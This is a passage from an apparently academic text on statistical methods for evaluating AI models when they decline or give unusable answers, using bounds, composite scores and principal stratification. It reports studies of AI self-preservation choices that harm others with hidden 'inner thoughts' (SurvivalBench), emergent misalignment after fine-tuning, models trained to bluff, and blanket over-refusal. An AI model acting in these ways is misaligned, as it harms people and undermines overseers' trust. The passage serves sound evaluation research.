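The last column is a measure now commonly called the "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduces a test of factual recall across many fields, describes it as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, plots the complement of this rate against a separate measure of knowledge. The rate helps show what a model does when it lacks the correct answer, but it is a selected comparison because it leaves out every question the model got right. If a model lost half its knowledge and declined the questions it could no longer answer, its hallucination rate would fall. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of leaderboards that includes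 this test, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest rate in 2026, at 1%.

### Filtering out incoherent replies

Some tests discard answers that the model gave. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence.

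Filtering out incoherent answers is reasonable, since a fragment of Python code in reply to a question about a model's wish is poor evidence about its values. But the answers are rated after fine-tuning, which can change how coherent they are. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67% of answers were coherent in the earlier work, and 99% with other training data. So the filter may remove a third of one model's answers and almost none of another's.

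Suppose that two such models are each misaligned in 10% of their coherent answers. Coherent but misaligned answers then make up 6.7% of all the first model's answers and 9.9% of the second's. The filtered rates are equal, but a user of the second model would see a misaligned answer of this kind about 1.5 times as often. Both measures are valid. The share of all answers requires no filter, but it falls as a model gives more incoherent answers, so the share of incoherent answers should be reported with it.

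Dropping cases does little harm when answers are missing for reasons unrelated to the model or the question. In a study described below, two of the judge models stopped partway through one task because the researchers' account with the provider ran out of money. Dropping the unfinished items makes the estimates less precise but gives no reason to expect bias, provided the items come in no special order. Dropping a refusal or an empty reply from a safety filter can bias the results, because the content of the question probably caused the missing answer.

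### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can bound the result without guessing what the missing answers would have been. To get these worst-case bounds, the analyst computes the result twice, filling every gap first with the least favourable value and then with the most favourable one.

Take the 1,000 questions of the running example, and suppose the developer wants to know how accurate the model would be if it had to answer everything. Without the cautious line it gets 440 right and declines 200. If all 200 would have been wrong, its accuracy is 44%, and if all would have been right, it is 64%. With the line it gets 360 right and declines 600, so its accuracy is somewhere between 36% and 96%. The effect of the line is lowest when the gaps go against the arm with the line and in favour of the arm without it:

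- lowest effect: 36 − 64 = −28 points
- highest effect: 96 − 44 = +52 points

This is a range for the controlled direct effect of the line, which is 0 in the example. The range includes 0, as it must, but it also includes the misleading 35 points from the selected comparison, so the developer can't rule out a 35-point effect from the bounds alone. The bounds do show that the data don't establish even the direction of the effect.

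For an outcome that runs from 0 to 1, the width of the range equals the share of missing cases in one arm plus the share in the other, here 20 + 60 = 80 points. Testing ten times as many questions wouldn't narrow it. A confidence interval, by contrast, covers sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. A real study has uncertainty from both missing cases and sampling error. The method also needs an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. If the outcome were the hours a repair takes, and some repairs had no recorded time, there would be no worst case to fill in.

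Assumptions can narrow the range, but the result then depends on them. It seems mild to assume that in each arm the declined questions are no easier for the model than the ones it answered. Accuracy on the declined questions, and therefore overall accuracy, is then at most 55% without the line and 90% with it. The effect lies between −19 and +46 points, which is still a very wide range. A stronger assumption is that the model would get at most 20% of any declined questions right, since it scored 20% on the hard questions it did answer. The effect then lies between −12 and +4 points, which rules out the 35-point improvement. But this assumes that the line would not raise accuracy on hard questions above 20%, and whether it does is a large part of what the developer wanted to find out.

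The same arithmetic applied to SimpleQA puts the share of questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini could answer correctly between 22% and 74%, and o4-mini's share between 24% and 25%. The newer model's share could be anywhere from 3 points lower to 50 points higher than the older one's, so its higher accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show that it could answer more questions correctly overall.

#### A judge that refuses

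*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges of other models' output, to see whether they return the same verdict when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. In one of the four tasks, the judge picks which of two passages from a medical collection is more relevant to a query. In 1,000 calls on this task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, refused 249 times, and gave 168 replies that the scoring program could not read. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same prompts.

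A rewording can change whether a judge answers at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore treat refusal as an outcome of the rewording, and point out that analyzing only the answered cases selects on a post-treatment variable. Their main score drops refusals and counts unreadable replies as disagreement. By that score, Sonnet's agreement between the two wordings on this task is 0.584, with worst-case bounds of 0.486 and 0.746. The judge could therefore be changing its verdict on anywhere from about a quarter to about half of the items.

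They also tried the more common remedy of comparing judges only on items that all of them answered. Three Claude models had 187 of the 250 items in common, and restricting the comparison to these changed none of their scores by more than 0.008. This is good evidence that the judges' scores don't differ because some skipped easier or harder items than others, but it doesn't show how Sonnet would have judged the passages it refused.

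Unreadable replies caused as much trouble as refusals. They made up 32.7% of Sonnet's replies in one arm and 12.2% in the other, perhaps because some versions of the instruction did not require a one-letter answer. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from format. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that this result is not evidence about how wording affects Sonnet's judgement, and they keep it in their table with a warning.

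#### Empty replies from a search agent

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a search tool and small collections of invented documents. In their test of anchoring, three documents in each collection support the right answer to a question and two support a wrong one. The first page of search results always contains one of each, and the two arms differ only in which comes first. The outcome is whether the model's final answer is that wrong one.

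Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 40 of 200 runs with the wrong document first and in 34 of 200 with the right document first. In the 135 collections where both runs produced a reply, the rate of wrong answers was 9.6 points higher with the wrong document first (confidence interval 2.7 to 16.7), which on its own suggests a modest effect. The worst-case bounds run from −8.5 to +28.5 points, so the missing replies leave even the direction of the effect uncertain. The bounds are 37 points wide because 20% of runs are missing in one arm and 17% in the other.

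For Claude Haiku 4.5, which had one missing run in one arm and two in the other, the bounds were 20.0 to 21.5 points. Xiao and Yu tried every way of filling in the missing runs for the nine models other than Fable, and the effect remained statistically detectable in all nine. So their general finding, that models lean towards whichever document they see first, does not depend on the missing data, although the result for Fable does.

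In a second test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer in one arm and no answer in the other. Fable gave 63 empty replies without the suggestion and 31 with it. The suggestion seems to have changed how often the model replied, and the bounds on the loss of accuracy ran from −30 to +17 points. Xiao and Yu left Fable out of this analysis. That is defensible for a single model, but it means the published results describe only models that reply reliably.

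### Giving every outcome a score

Bounds describe what the data can't determine about answers the model never gave, but many decisions don't depend on those answers. A developer choosing between two prompts cares about what users will receive, including refusals. A composite outcome scores every possible later choice, so no case drops out and the comparison measures a total effect.

In the running example, suppose a right answer scores +1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −k, where k is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The line gives up 80 right answers and avoids 320 wrong ones, so it raises the total score if 320k > 80, that is, if k > 0.25.

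| Penalty k for a wrong answer | Score per 100 questions, without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 36 | −8 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | +24 |
| 3 | −64 | 24 | +88 |

The break-even value of k is 0.25 because the model is right on 20% of the hard questions that the line makes it decline. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k), or 20% when k is 0.25. Anyone who would deduct more than a quarter of a right answer's credit for a wrong answer should want the model to stop guessing at those questions. On SimpleQA, the newer model gives up 2 right answers per hundred questions and avoids 49 wrong ones, so it scores higher for any k above about 0.04.

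Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same relation in the other direction. They choose a confidence level t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), so that answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model's confidence exceeds t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With no penalty (k = 0), declining is never the best response, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to bluff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where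 they hold accuracy-based tests partly responsible for unwarranted guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the penalty. This seems fair to the model, and without a stated threshold no single model can be best for every user unless it is always right. But the statement is an instruction that affects when the model declines. An experimenter measuring some other change, such as a round of training, needs the same statement in both arms, and the result then applies to a model that has been told how it will be scored.

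The choice of k can change which model ranks first. The AA-Omniscience index uses k = 1. According to Artificial Analysis, it runs from −100 to 100, does not penalise refusals, and is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. On the 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the highest index, 44, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. The small model with the lowest hallucination rate leads on neither measure. Fable's two figures imply that it is wrong on roughly 24% of the questions and neither right nor wrong on the remaining 9%. Someone who sets k slightly below 1, so that a wrong answer counts slightly less than a right one, might well rank Fable first.

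Since k has this much influence, the experimenter should fix it before seeing the results, or report results for a range of values, as in the table above. The value should depend on the intended use, because a wrong drug dose shouldn't carry the same penalty as a wrong trivia answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that a single penalty reflecting real harm is impractical for a general benchmark.

A composite score also combines how often a model chooses an answer with which answer it chooses, and a researcher may want to measure these separately. When a model declined to choose between the conflicting documents, Xiao and Yu counted the reply as not adopting the wrong answer. GLM-5 declined in about 91% of its runs with the wrong document first and 86% of the others. Its anchoring effect, 7.6 points, was the smallest of the ten. That figure correctly measures how often the order of results leads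 GLM-5 to a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence that the model resists anchoring, because GLM-5 so rarely chose either answer.

#### When another model fills the gap

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that can pass a flagged question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers therefore had to decide which model's answers to score. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with this fallback switched on and recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions.

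Counting refusals as failures can make little difference to a model's overall score but a large difference to its score on a single test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company Vals AI gave the model an overall score of 75.14% when an older model answered the questions it refused, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. The older model must have correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

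Both figures are total effects of a sort, the higher one for customers with the fallback and the lower one for customers without it. Neither measures how much science Fable knows. If it had answered the questions it refused, its score could have been anywhere from 55.56% to 93.18% or higher.

### The strategies of clinical trials

Medical statisticians have faced these choices for longer, and regulators have published guidance on them. ICH E9(R1), an addendum to an international guideline on the statistics of clinical trials, uses the term "intercurrent event" for something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. A typical case is a patient who stops taking a cancer drug because of its side effects. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial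 with several authors from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists the guideline's five strategies for handling these events, each of which has a counterpart in tests of models.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the patient stopped the drug | Use an outcome that exists even after a refusal, such as whether the user ends up with the right answer |
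| Composite | Make stopping part of the outcome, for instance as a failure | Score a declined question as 0 and a wrong answer as −k |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if nobody had stopped | Estimate accuracy if the model had to answer |
| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the moment of stopping | Measure an agent's progress up to the point where it gives up |
| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect among patients who would continue under either treatment | Estimate the effect on questions the model would answer in both arms |

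The list does not include comparing only the patients who stayed on their assigned drug. Like accuracy among attempts, this comparison uses a selected group, and Zhou and colleagues point out that it has no causal interpretation when the treatment affects who stops.

The guideline makes the strategy part of the definition of the effect, along with the population, treatment, endpoint and summary measure. Investigators therefore choose it when they decide what to ask, before they find gaps in the data. The guideline also allows different strategies for different events. A test of a model could treat a refusal as part of the outcome, rerun calls that failed because of a network fault, and use bounds for unexplained empty replies. This seems better than a single rule because these gaps have different causes.

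The hypothetical strategy is easier to apply to models than to patients because a developer can often make the model answer, as Zong and colleagues did.

### Models that refuse everything

If a composite counts refusals as harmless, a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. For the same reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues rejected a scoring rule that would have treated refusal as just another verdict, since a judge that refused every item would have agreed with itself perfectly.

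This problem arises in SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios from *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) in which an AI agent faces a threat such as replacement by a competitor. The model must choose between a safe option that may lead to its shutdown and a risky one that preserves it but harms someone else. The prompt asks for a "superficial thought" to show to users and an "inner thought" to keep hidden, each ending in a choice. These are the results for the inner choices of four of the 20 models.

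| Model | Safe | Risky | Refused | Risky, among choices made | Worst-case bounds on risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% to 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.8% | 2.9% | 32.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% to 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 67.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 25% | 0.1% to 99.7% |

All four models have low rates of risky choices. For the Qwen model, this does indicate safety, at least in these scenarios, because it almost always picks the safe option. The test provides almost no information about GPT-oss-120B. If we excluded its refusals, it would go from one of the safest models to one that chooses the risky option a quarter of the time, based on about four scenarios. Lu and colleagues similarly note that most of the models with low rates of risky choices refuse often, and that nobody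 knows what these models would do if they had to choose.

The refusals are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues regard refusing as a poor safety strategy, since it stops the agent from doing its job when a safe option is available. But an agent that halts in a crisis is arguably much better than one that harms people, and a composite score can reflect this by placing refusal between the safe and harmful choices. The models may not have been reacting to the crisis at all, however. GPT-5's thinking mode refused most cases, presumably because of rules that protect its hidden reasoning, so Lu and colleagues left it out of the test. If other models were also refusing the request for an "inner thought", their refusals show little about how they would behave as agents under threat.

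Factual tests have the same weakness. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. Llama 3.1 8B makes something up only 7.3% of the time, against 73.3% for Gemma 3. But the models that decline most often on invented concepts also tend to decline more often on real ones, so some of the apparent reliability is probably a general readiness to decline. A test with only trick questions can't detect this, so it also has to include questions that a good model should answer, and report how often models decline each kind.

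The best answer to the objection is to report the rates of right, wrong, declined and unusable answers for each arm. Readers can then apply any penalty, work out the bounds and see whether a model makes few errors because it answers well or because it often declines. Counting declined and unusable replies separately also matters. If Bellibatlu and colleagues had merged them, Sonnet would have appeared to break the required format in 41.7% of its replies, when the rate among replies where it attempted an answer was 22.4%.

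The model may decline different questions in the two arms even when the decline rates are equal. An experimenter who uses the same questions in both arms can therefore also publish a cross-tabulation of the results in one arm against the results in the other. In the running example, it would show 400 questions moving from answered to declined and none moving the other way.

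## The effect on cases where the choice would be the same either way

Such a cross-tabulation identifies the 400 easy questions, which the model answers with or without the cautious line in its prompt. Both arms contain these same questions, so any difference in accuracy on them is an effect of the line. Most experiments can't produce this table because each person or case is in only one arm. Statisticians have worked out how much they can still learn from the data about cases where the choice would be the same either way, but they disagree about whether those cases are worth studying.

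### Four groups of questions

A principal stratum is a group of cases with the same pair of potential choices, S(0) and S(1). If the choice is between answering and declining, there are four strata. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed these groups in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* as a general way to compare treatments while accounting for a later variable.

| Stratum | Number of questions | Accuracy without the line | Accuracy with the line |
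|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in both arms | 400 | 90% | 90% |
| Answered only without the line | 400 | 20% | no answer |
| Answered only with the line | 0 | no answer | none to score |
| Answered in neither arm | 200 | no answer | no answer |

The treatment determines which of the two potential choices we observe but has no effect on the pair itself, as Rubin (2006) explains in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*. In the causal graph, no arrow runs from T to the pair, so conditioning on the pair doesn't make T and difficulty dependent. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) therefore treat strata like traits that exist before treatment, and regard the effects within them as conceptually the same as ordinary subgroup effects. An effect on always-answered questions is like an effect on history questions, except that we can't directly see which questions are always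 answered.

In symbols, the effect on the always-answered questions is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = 1, S(1) = 1].

Both averages cover the same questions, so the composition term that distorted the selected comparison is zero.

### When the outcome does not exist

So far, a declined question has usually scored 0. If the outcome is instead whether the model's answer is correct, a declined question has no outcome. Only the always-answered questions then have an outcome in both arms, so the line can have an effect on correctness only for those questions.

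Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. *Principal Stratification* (2018), a set of lecture slides, describes a trial of 336 patients on ventilators in which doctors interrupted the sedation of a random half. Of those patients, 58% lived, compared with 39% of the others. Suppose a researcher also wants to know how the interruptions affected later cognitive function. Comparing survivors is unfair because the treatment changed who survived. Counting death as the worst possible result makes the comparison fair, but the difference in survival would dominate it. The remaining option is to consider only the effect on patients who would have lived with or without the interruptions.

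Rubin's invented example shows how far a comparison of survivors can be from the effect on patients who would live either way. A fifth of patients would live under either treatment, and the new drug raises their quality of life from 700 to 900. Two-fifths would live only with the drug, with a quality of life of 600, and a fifth would live only without it, with a quality of life of 800. The rest would die either way. The drug therefore raises survival from 40% to 60%. But survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so comparing them makes the drug seem to lower quality of life.

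Rubin objects to giving death a score because any score implies a trade-off between dying and living badly, which people disagree about. If his four groups were equal in size and death counted as 0, the average effect on quality of life would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0. The drug would appear useless, even though it leaves the overall survival rate unchanged and helps every patient who would live either way. The objection is weaker when a model declines a question, because a developer can report results for several penalties or require the model to guess.

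### Trimming bounds

Suppose now that the developer can't match questions across arms, perhaps because each arm received a different random sample of 1,000. The developer knows only that the model answered 800 questions without the line, 440 of them correctly, and 400 with it, 360 of them correctly. An assumption called monotonicity makes it possible to bound the effect on the always-answered questions. It means that the intervention pushes the choice in one direction only, so here the line never makes the model answer a question it would otherwise have declined. The calculation then runs as follows:

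1. Every question the model answers with the line is one it would also answer without it. The always-answered questions are therefore 40% of the total, and the model gets 90% of them right with the line.
2. Without the line, the model answers 80% of the questions. Half of these answered questions are always-answered, but the developer doesn't know which half.
3. At best, that half contains only right answers, which is possible because there are 440 of them. Accuracy without the line is then 100%.
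4. At worst, the half contains all 360 wrong answers and only 40 right ones, for an accuracy of 10%.
5. The effect is therefore between 90 − 100 = −10 points and 90 − 10 = +80 points.

These are called trimming bounds because analysts drop the best or worst results from the arm with more answers until both arms are the same size. In *Beyond principal ignorability*, Chen, Harhay and Li (2026) trace bounds of this form to Zhang and Rubin (2003). Lee (2009) used the same approach for samples with missing outcomes.

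The range is 90 points wide because trimming removes half of the answers. It includes both the true effect of 0 and the misleading figure of 35 points, so it is of little use. If the line had made the model decline only 40 of the 800 questions, the range would be about 5 points wide. Trimming bounds are therefore most useful when an intervention changes the choice in few cases.

The monotonicity assumption can also be wrong. A model instructed to "say you don't know if you are unsure" might interpret this as permission to answer whenever it is fairly sure, including on topics it used to avoid. Without the assumption, the developer can infer only that at least 200 questions are always-answered, because 800 and 400 add up to 200 more than the total. The bounds widen to −20 and +100 points. Zhou and colleagues distinguish monotonicity for each individual from a weaker, stochastic version, which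 requires only that the choice be at least as likely in one arm as in the other. Answer rates of 80% and 40% support the weaker version, but the calculation above depends on the stronger one.

Information from before the experiment can narrow the range. Suppose the developer had rated every question as easy or hard, and the ratings were right for 80% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Among the questions rated easy, the model answers 400 without the line (304 correctly) and 320 with it. Among those rated hard, it answers 400 without the line (136 correctly) and 80 with it. Trimming each set separately and combining the results gives an effect between −6 and +34 points, so even these rough ratings rule out the 35-point improvement.

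### Principal ignorability

To get a single estimate, analysts often assume principal ignorability. In *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability*, Zhang, Doss and Huling (2026) define this as requiring the measured traits to account for all the relevant differences in average outcome between strata. In the running example, questions with the same rating would have to be equally easy for the model, whether or not the line makes it decline them. Zhang and colleagues show that if monotonicity also holds, the effect on always-answered cases with given traits equals the selected comparison among cases with those traits. The overall effect is an average of these comparisons, weighted by how common the traits are among always-answered cases.

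With no ratings, the estimate is the original 35 points. With the rough ratings, the selected comparison is 14 points among questions rated easy and 56 among those rated hard, for a weighted average of about 22. Only perfect ratings would bring the estimate down to zero. The assumption is that, once the developer's measurements are taken into account, the model's decision to decline is unrelated to its chance of being right. This is hard to believe for an instruction to decline when unsure, which is useful only if the model can partly predict whether it will be right.

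Chen and colleagues show how to relax the assumption gradually. The analyst chooses a bounding factor, which limits how many times higher the average outcome can be in one stratum than in another that looks the same in the data. The formula applies the limit to wrong answers as well as right ones, so the factor must be large enough for both.

| Bounding factor | Effect on always-answered questions |
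|---|---|
| 1 (principal ignorability) | +35 |
| 2 | +20 to +50 |
| 8 | 0 to +70 |
| No limit (trimming bounds) | −10 to +80 |

The true factor is 8, because without the line the model is wrong on 80% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones. An analyst who looked only at right answers, where the ratio is 90% to 20%, would choose 4.5 and wrongly rule out an effect of zero. A developer can use the table to see how strong the hidden differences must be before the apparent improvement could vanish, but not to tell which factor is correct.

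### Reasoning about the other cases

*Post-treatment problems* (Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre, 2026) proposes a target that depends on only one potential choice. This target, the treatment reactive average causal effect, or TRACE, is the total effect on the cases that would make the choice under the intervention, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = 1]. It is the first term in the earlier split of the selected comparison. Joffe and colleagues had already defined effects for groups of this kind, and Hazlett and colleagues mainly add a simple way to estimate them.

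The method starts from the fact that the total effect is a weighted average over the cases that would make the choice and the cases that wouldn't. If declined questions score 0, the running example gives

−8 = 0.4 × TRACE + 0.6 × (effect on the questions the model declines with the line).

So any limit on the last term also limits the TRACE. For the TRACE to be +35 points, the last term would have to be about −37, meaning the model would have answered 220 of those 600 questions correctly without the line. If the developer is confident that the model would have got at most 20% of them right, the TRACE can't exceed +10. Trimming bounds set the lower limit at −10, even without monotonicity.

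This judgement replaces assumptions that are often harder to defend. Estimates for always-answered cases usually rely on monotonicity and on equal average outcomes in different strata. If nobody has set the choice, estimating a controlled direct effect requires that the choice and the outcome share no unmeasured cause. Instrumental variables estimation, which uses random assignment to estimate the effect of the choice itself, requires that the intervention affect the outcome only through the choice. Hazlett and colleagues instead ask how much the intervention could have affected outcomes in cases where it didn't change the choice. An exercise programme, for instance, is unlikely to do much for the health of people who never attend. Their method needs a total effect, so every case must have an outcome, and a developer must first decide how to score a declined question.

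Hazlett and colleagues apply it to a community policing programme in Liberia, which was randomly assigned to 45 of 93 eligible communities. The programme reduced reported mob violence by 0.23 incidents a year on average, but many communities didn't carry it out fully. They count a community as having carried it out if more than 20% of residents surveyed knew of a local watch group. If the programme had no effect in the other communities, it reduced violence by 0.59 incidents a year in those that would carry it out. But trimming bounds put the largest reduction compatible with the data at 0.438. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the programme also reduced violence by roughly 0.1 in the other communities, although sampling error could explain the conflict between the two figures.

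Sometimes the effect on the other cases has to be zero. For example, officers can't use force during a stop they never make. Hazlett and colleagues point out that if officers would never stop a driver only because they saw the driver as non-minority, the TRACE can be calculated from the total effect and the rate at which they stop minority drivers. In the running example, the model answers 800 of the 1,000 questions without the line. Under monotonicity, the line can't affect the other 200, so dividing the total effect of −8 points by 0.8 gives the effect of −10 points on those 800 found earlier.

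### What reruns add

All these methods compensate for seeing each case in only one arm. A developer whose model always gives the same output for the same input doesn't need them, because the developer can run the same 1,000 questions in both arms. This shows that the effect on the 400 always-answered questions is zero, whereas trimming bounds could only place it between −10 and +80 points. The developer can also check monotonicity directly, by looking for questions that the model answers only with the line.

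Most models sample their outputs, however, so a question may belong to different strata in different rollouts. Suppose the model answers a question in 70% of rollouts in each arm. If rollouts that answer in one arm always pair with rollouts that answer in the other, 70% of the pairs are always-answered and 30% are never-answered. If the pairing is independent, 49% have an answer in both arms, 42% in only one and 9% in neither. If refusals in one arm pair with answers in the other as far as possible, only 40% have an answer in both. All three cases have the same answer rates and differ only in how rollouts are paired across the arms.

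The estimated effect can also depend on how rollouts with the line correspond to rollouts without it. Suppose that without the line, a model always answers a certain question and is right 60% of the time. With the line, it is right in 60% of rollouts, wrong in 10% and declines in 30%, so its accuracy when it answers rises from 60% to 86%. The line may only have turned three-quarters of the wrong answers into refusals, or it may have led the model to correct some of its errors and to decline in other rollouts where it would have been right.

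#### Matching the random numbers

One way to choose between these accounts is to save the random numbers behind a rollout and reuse them in the other arm. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. In the Gumbel-max method, the sampling program draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest sum. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

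Counterfactual token generation reuses those numbers. The developer records them during a rollout without the line, adds the line, and applies the same numbers to the model's new probabilities. The new text is an estimate of what that particular rollout would have been with the line. At a given step, another token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's.

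Another method gets the probabilities right too. A program lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with each token's length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a single random number falls. Reusing that number gives a different counterfactual, which depends on the order of the tokens. We can see how much this matters by treating a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal as three single tokens with the probabilities above.

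| How the random numbers match | Accuracy without the line, in rollouts that answer with it | Effect on always-answered rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One number, in the order right, refusal, wrong | 86% | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 66% | +20 |
| Independent numbers in each arm | 60% | +26 |
| One number, in the order wrong, right, refusal | 43% | +43 |

All four methods produce right answers, wrong answers and refusals at identical rates in each arm, so more rollouts can't show which matching is correct. Monotonicity doesn't help either, because all four satisfy it: without the line, the model never declines this question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives the general reason. A randomised experiment identifies the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately, but effects within principal strata also depend on the joint distribution of the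 potential outcomes under the two treatments.

If rollouts are matched using the program's actual sampling method and random numbers, the "effect" of the line partly describes the sampling code. Replacing the program with another that produces the same outputs at the same rates would change this effect, even though the model and the prompt stayed the same. The matching also becomes arbitrary once the two texts diverge, because the fiftieth random draw may decide the middle of a calculation in one rollout and the start of an apology in the other.

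A developer can avoid the problem by grouping questions instead of rollouts. Joffe and colleagues suggest defining groups by how likely a case is to make the choice in each arm, given what is known beforehand. The developer can estimate this likelihood for each question from a separate set of rollouts, then compare the arms on questions the model answers at least 95% of the time in both. For these questions, at least 90% of rollout pairs have an answer in both arms however the randomness matches, so selection can affect few pairs. The comparison excludes questions the model answers only some of the time, but the developer can report bounds for those.

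### The dispute over these groups

Zhou and colleagues call the principal stratum strategy conceptually controversial. Much of the argument followed Pearl's *Principal Stratification* (2011). Pearl accepts using strata to classify cases and to help estimate effects on a whole population. He also accepts them as the target when a question really concerns such a group, as in truncation by death. He objects to researchers who consider only effects within strata and change their question to fit. Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further and reject the survivor group as a target even in truncation by death.

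One complaint is that nobody can identify the members of a stratum, because membership depends on a person's choice in both arms and a trial reveals only one. Pearl adds that membership can change, since people who take their medicine during a study may not take it afterwards. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen applied this complaint to people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine. Researchers don't know who these people are in the trial, or who they would be in the next population.

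Defenders reply that methods such as trimming bounds can be used to learn about a group's average without identifying its members. Joffe and colleagues also note that monotonicity makes it possible to identify some members. If a treatment sometimes prevents kidney failure and never causes it, a treated patient whose kidneys fail would also have had kidney failure without treatment. *A Refreshing Account of Principal Stratification* (Mealli and Mattei, 2012) recommends Bayesian methods for inferring membership. These replies work for the people in the study, but they don't show that the same kind of people would be in the group elsewhere. With a predictable model, a developer can identify the members by rerunning the questions, and can do this again after an update.

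Dawid and Didelez have a deeper objection, which is that the group may not exist. Their argument has four steps:

1. A stratum combines a person's choices under two treatments, which never occur together.
2. The combination is a real feature of the person only if something measurable before treatment would, together with the treatment, determine the choice exactly.
3. People's reactions are usually partly random, whatever one measures about them.
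4. There is therefore usually no fact about which stratum a person belongs to, and no effect on its members to estimate.

An ideally rational person's preferences would determine every choice, but subjects in real psychology experiments often react differently from how they said they would.

Defenders of strata reject the second step. Rubin treats both potential outcomes as facts about a patient, even though nobody can observe them together, and regards learning about them as the purpose of the study. Ordinary average effects also compare two outcomes that never occur together. But Wu and Wang's distinction makes clear that an average effect depends only on the separate distribution of each outcome, while a stratum depends on how the two are paired. Chen and colleagues let analysts vary an odds ratio that describes this pairing. In the running example, the number of always-answered questions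 is 400 under monotonicity, 320 if the two potential choices are independent, and 200 if they are as opposed as possible. Varying the ratio shows how much a conclusion depends on the pairing, but not whether a true pairing exists.

Sampled models are an odd test of the second step, because their choices are determined by something measurable, the random numbers in the sampling program. By Dawid and Didelez's standard, the strata of individual rollouts could therefore be real. But the four matchings above give four different effects for identical behaviour. Dawid and Didelez warn that a stratum analysis may be inappropriate even when the condition holds, and this seems to be such a case.

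The last main complaint is that the effect is of little use. A doctor has to choose a treatment before knowing whether the patient would survive either way, so Dawid and Didelez see little value in knowing the effect on patients who would. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the group may be small or even empty. Pearl objects that the group leaves out the people who matter. If researchers define the direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education by strata, they can study it only in families where that income didn't affect the father's education. The always-answered questions similarly exclude the 400 hard questions, where the line has all its effect. A developer deciding whether to use the line should therefore look at the total effect.

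Defenders point to questions that are about such a group. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, argue that some effects of vaccines on people who become infected anyway are scientifically interesting. At the Pennsylvania panel, Devan Mehrotra defended the approach as the planned primary analysis of a landmark HIV vaccine trial. Rubin adds that regulators often approve drugs on evidence from very sick patients, although doctors then prescribe them to healthier people, most of whom would survive either way. Mealli and Mattei think researchers can use strata to judge whether the assumptions behind other methods are plausible, even when strata don't answer the main question. Dawid and Didelez concede that people who would take a drug if encouraged could be of direct interest, if such a group exists, because doctors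 can encourage patients but not force them.

In *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, Joffe (2011) calls both concepts good ideas taken too far. That seems right for tests of models. The effect on questions the model would answer with either prompt is a poor basis for choosing a prompt, but it can help explain why accuracy rose.

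## Choosing which transcripts to score when testing written reasoning

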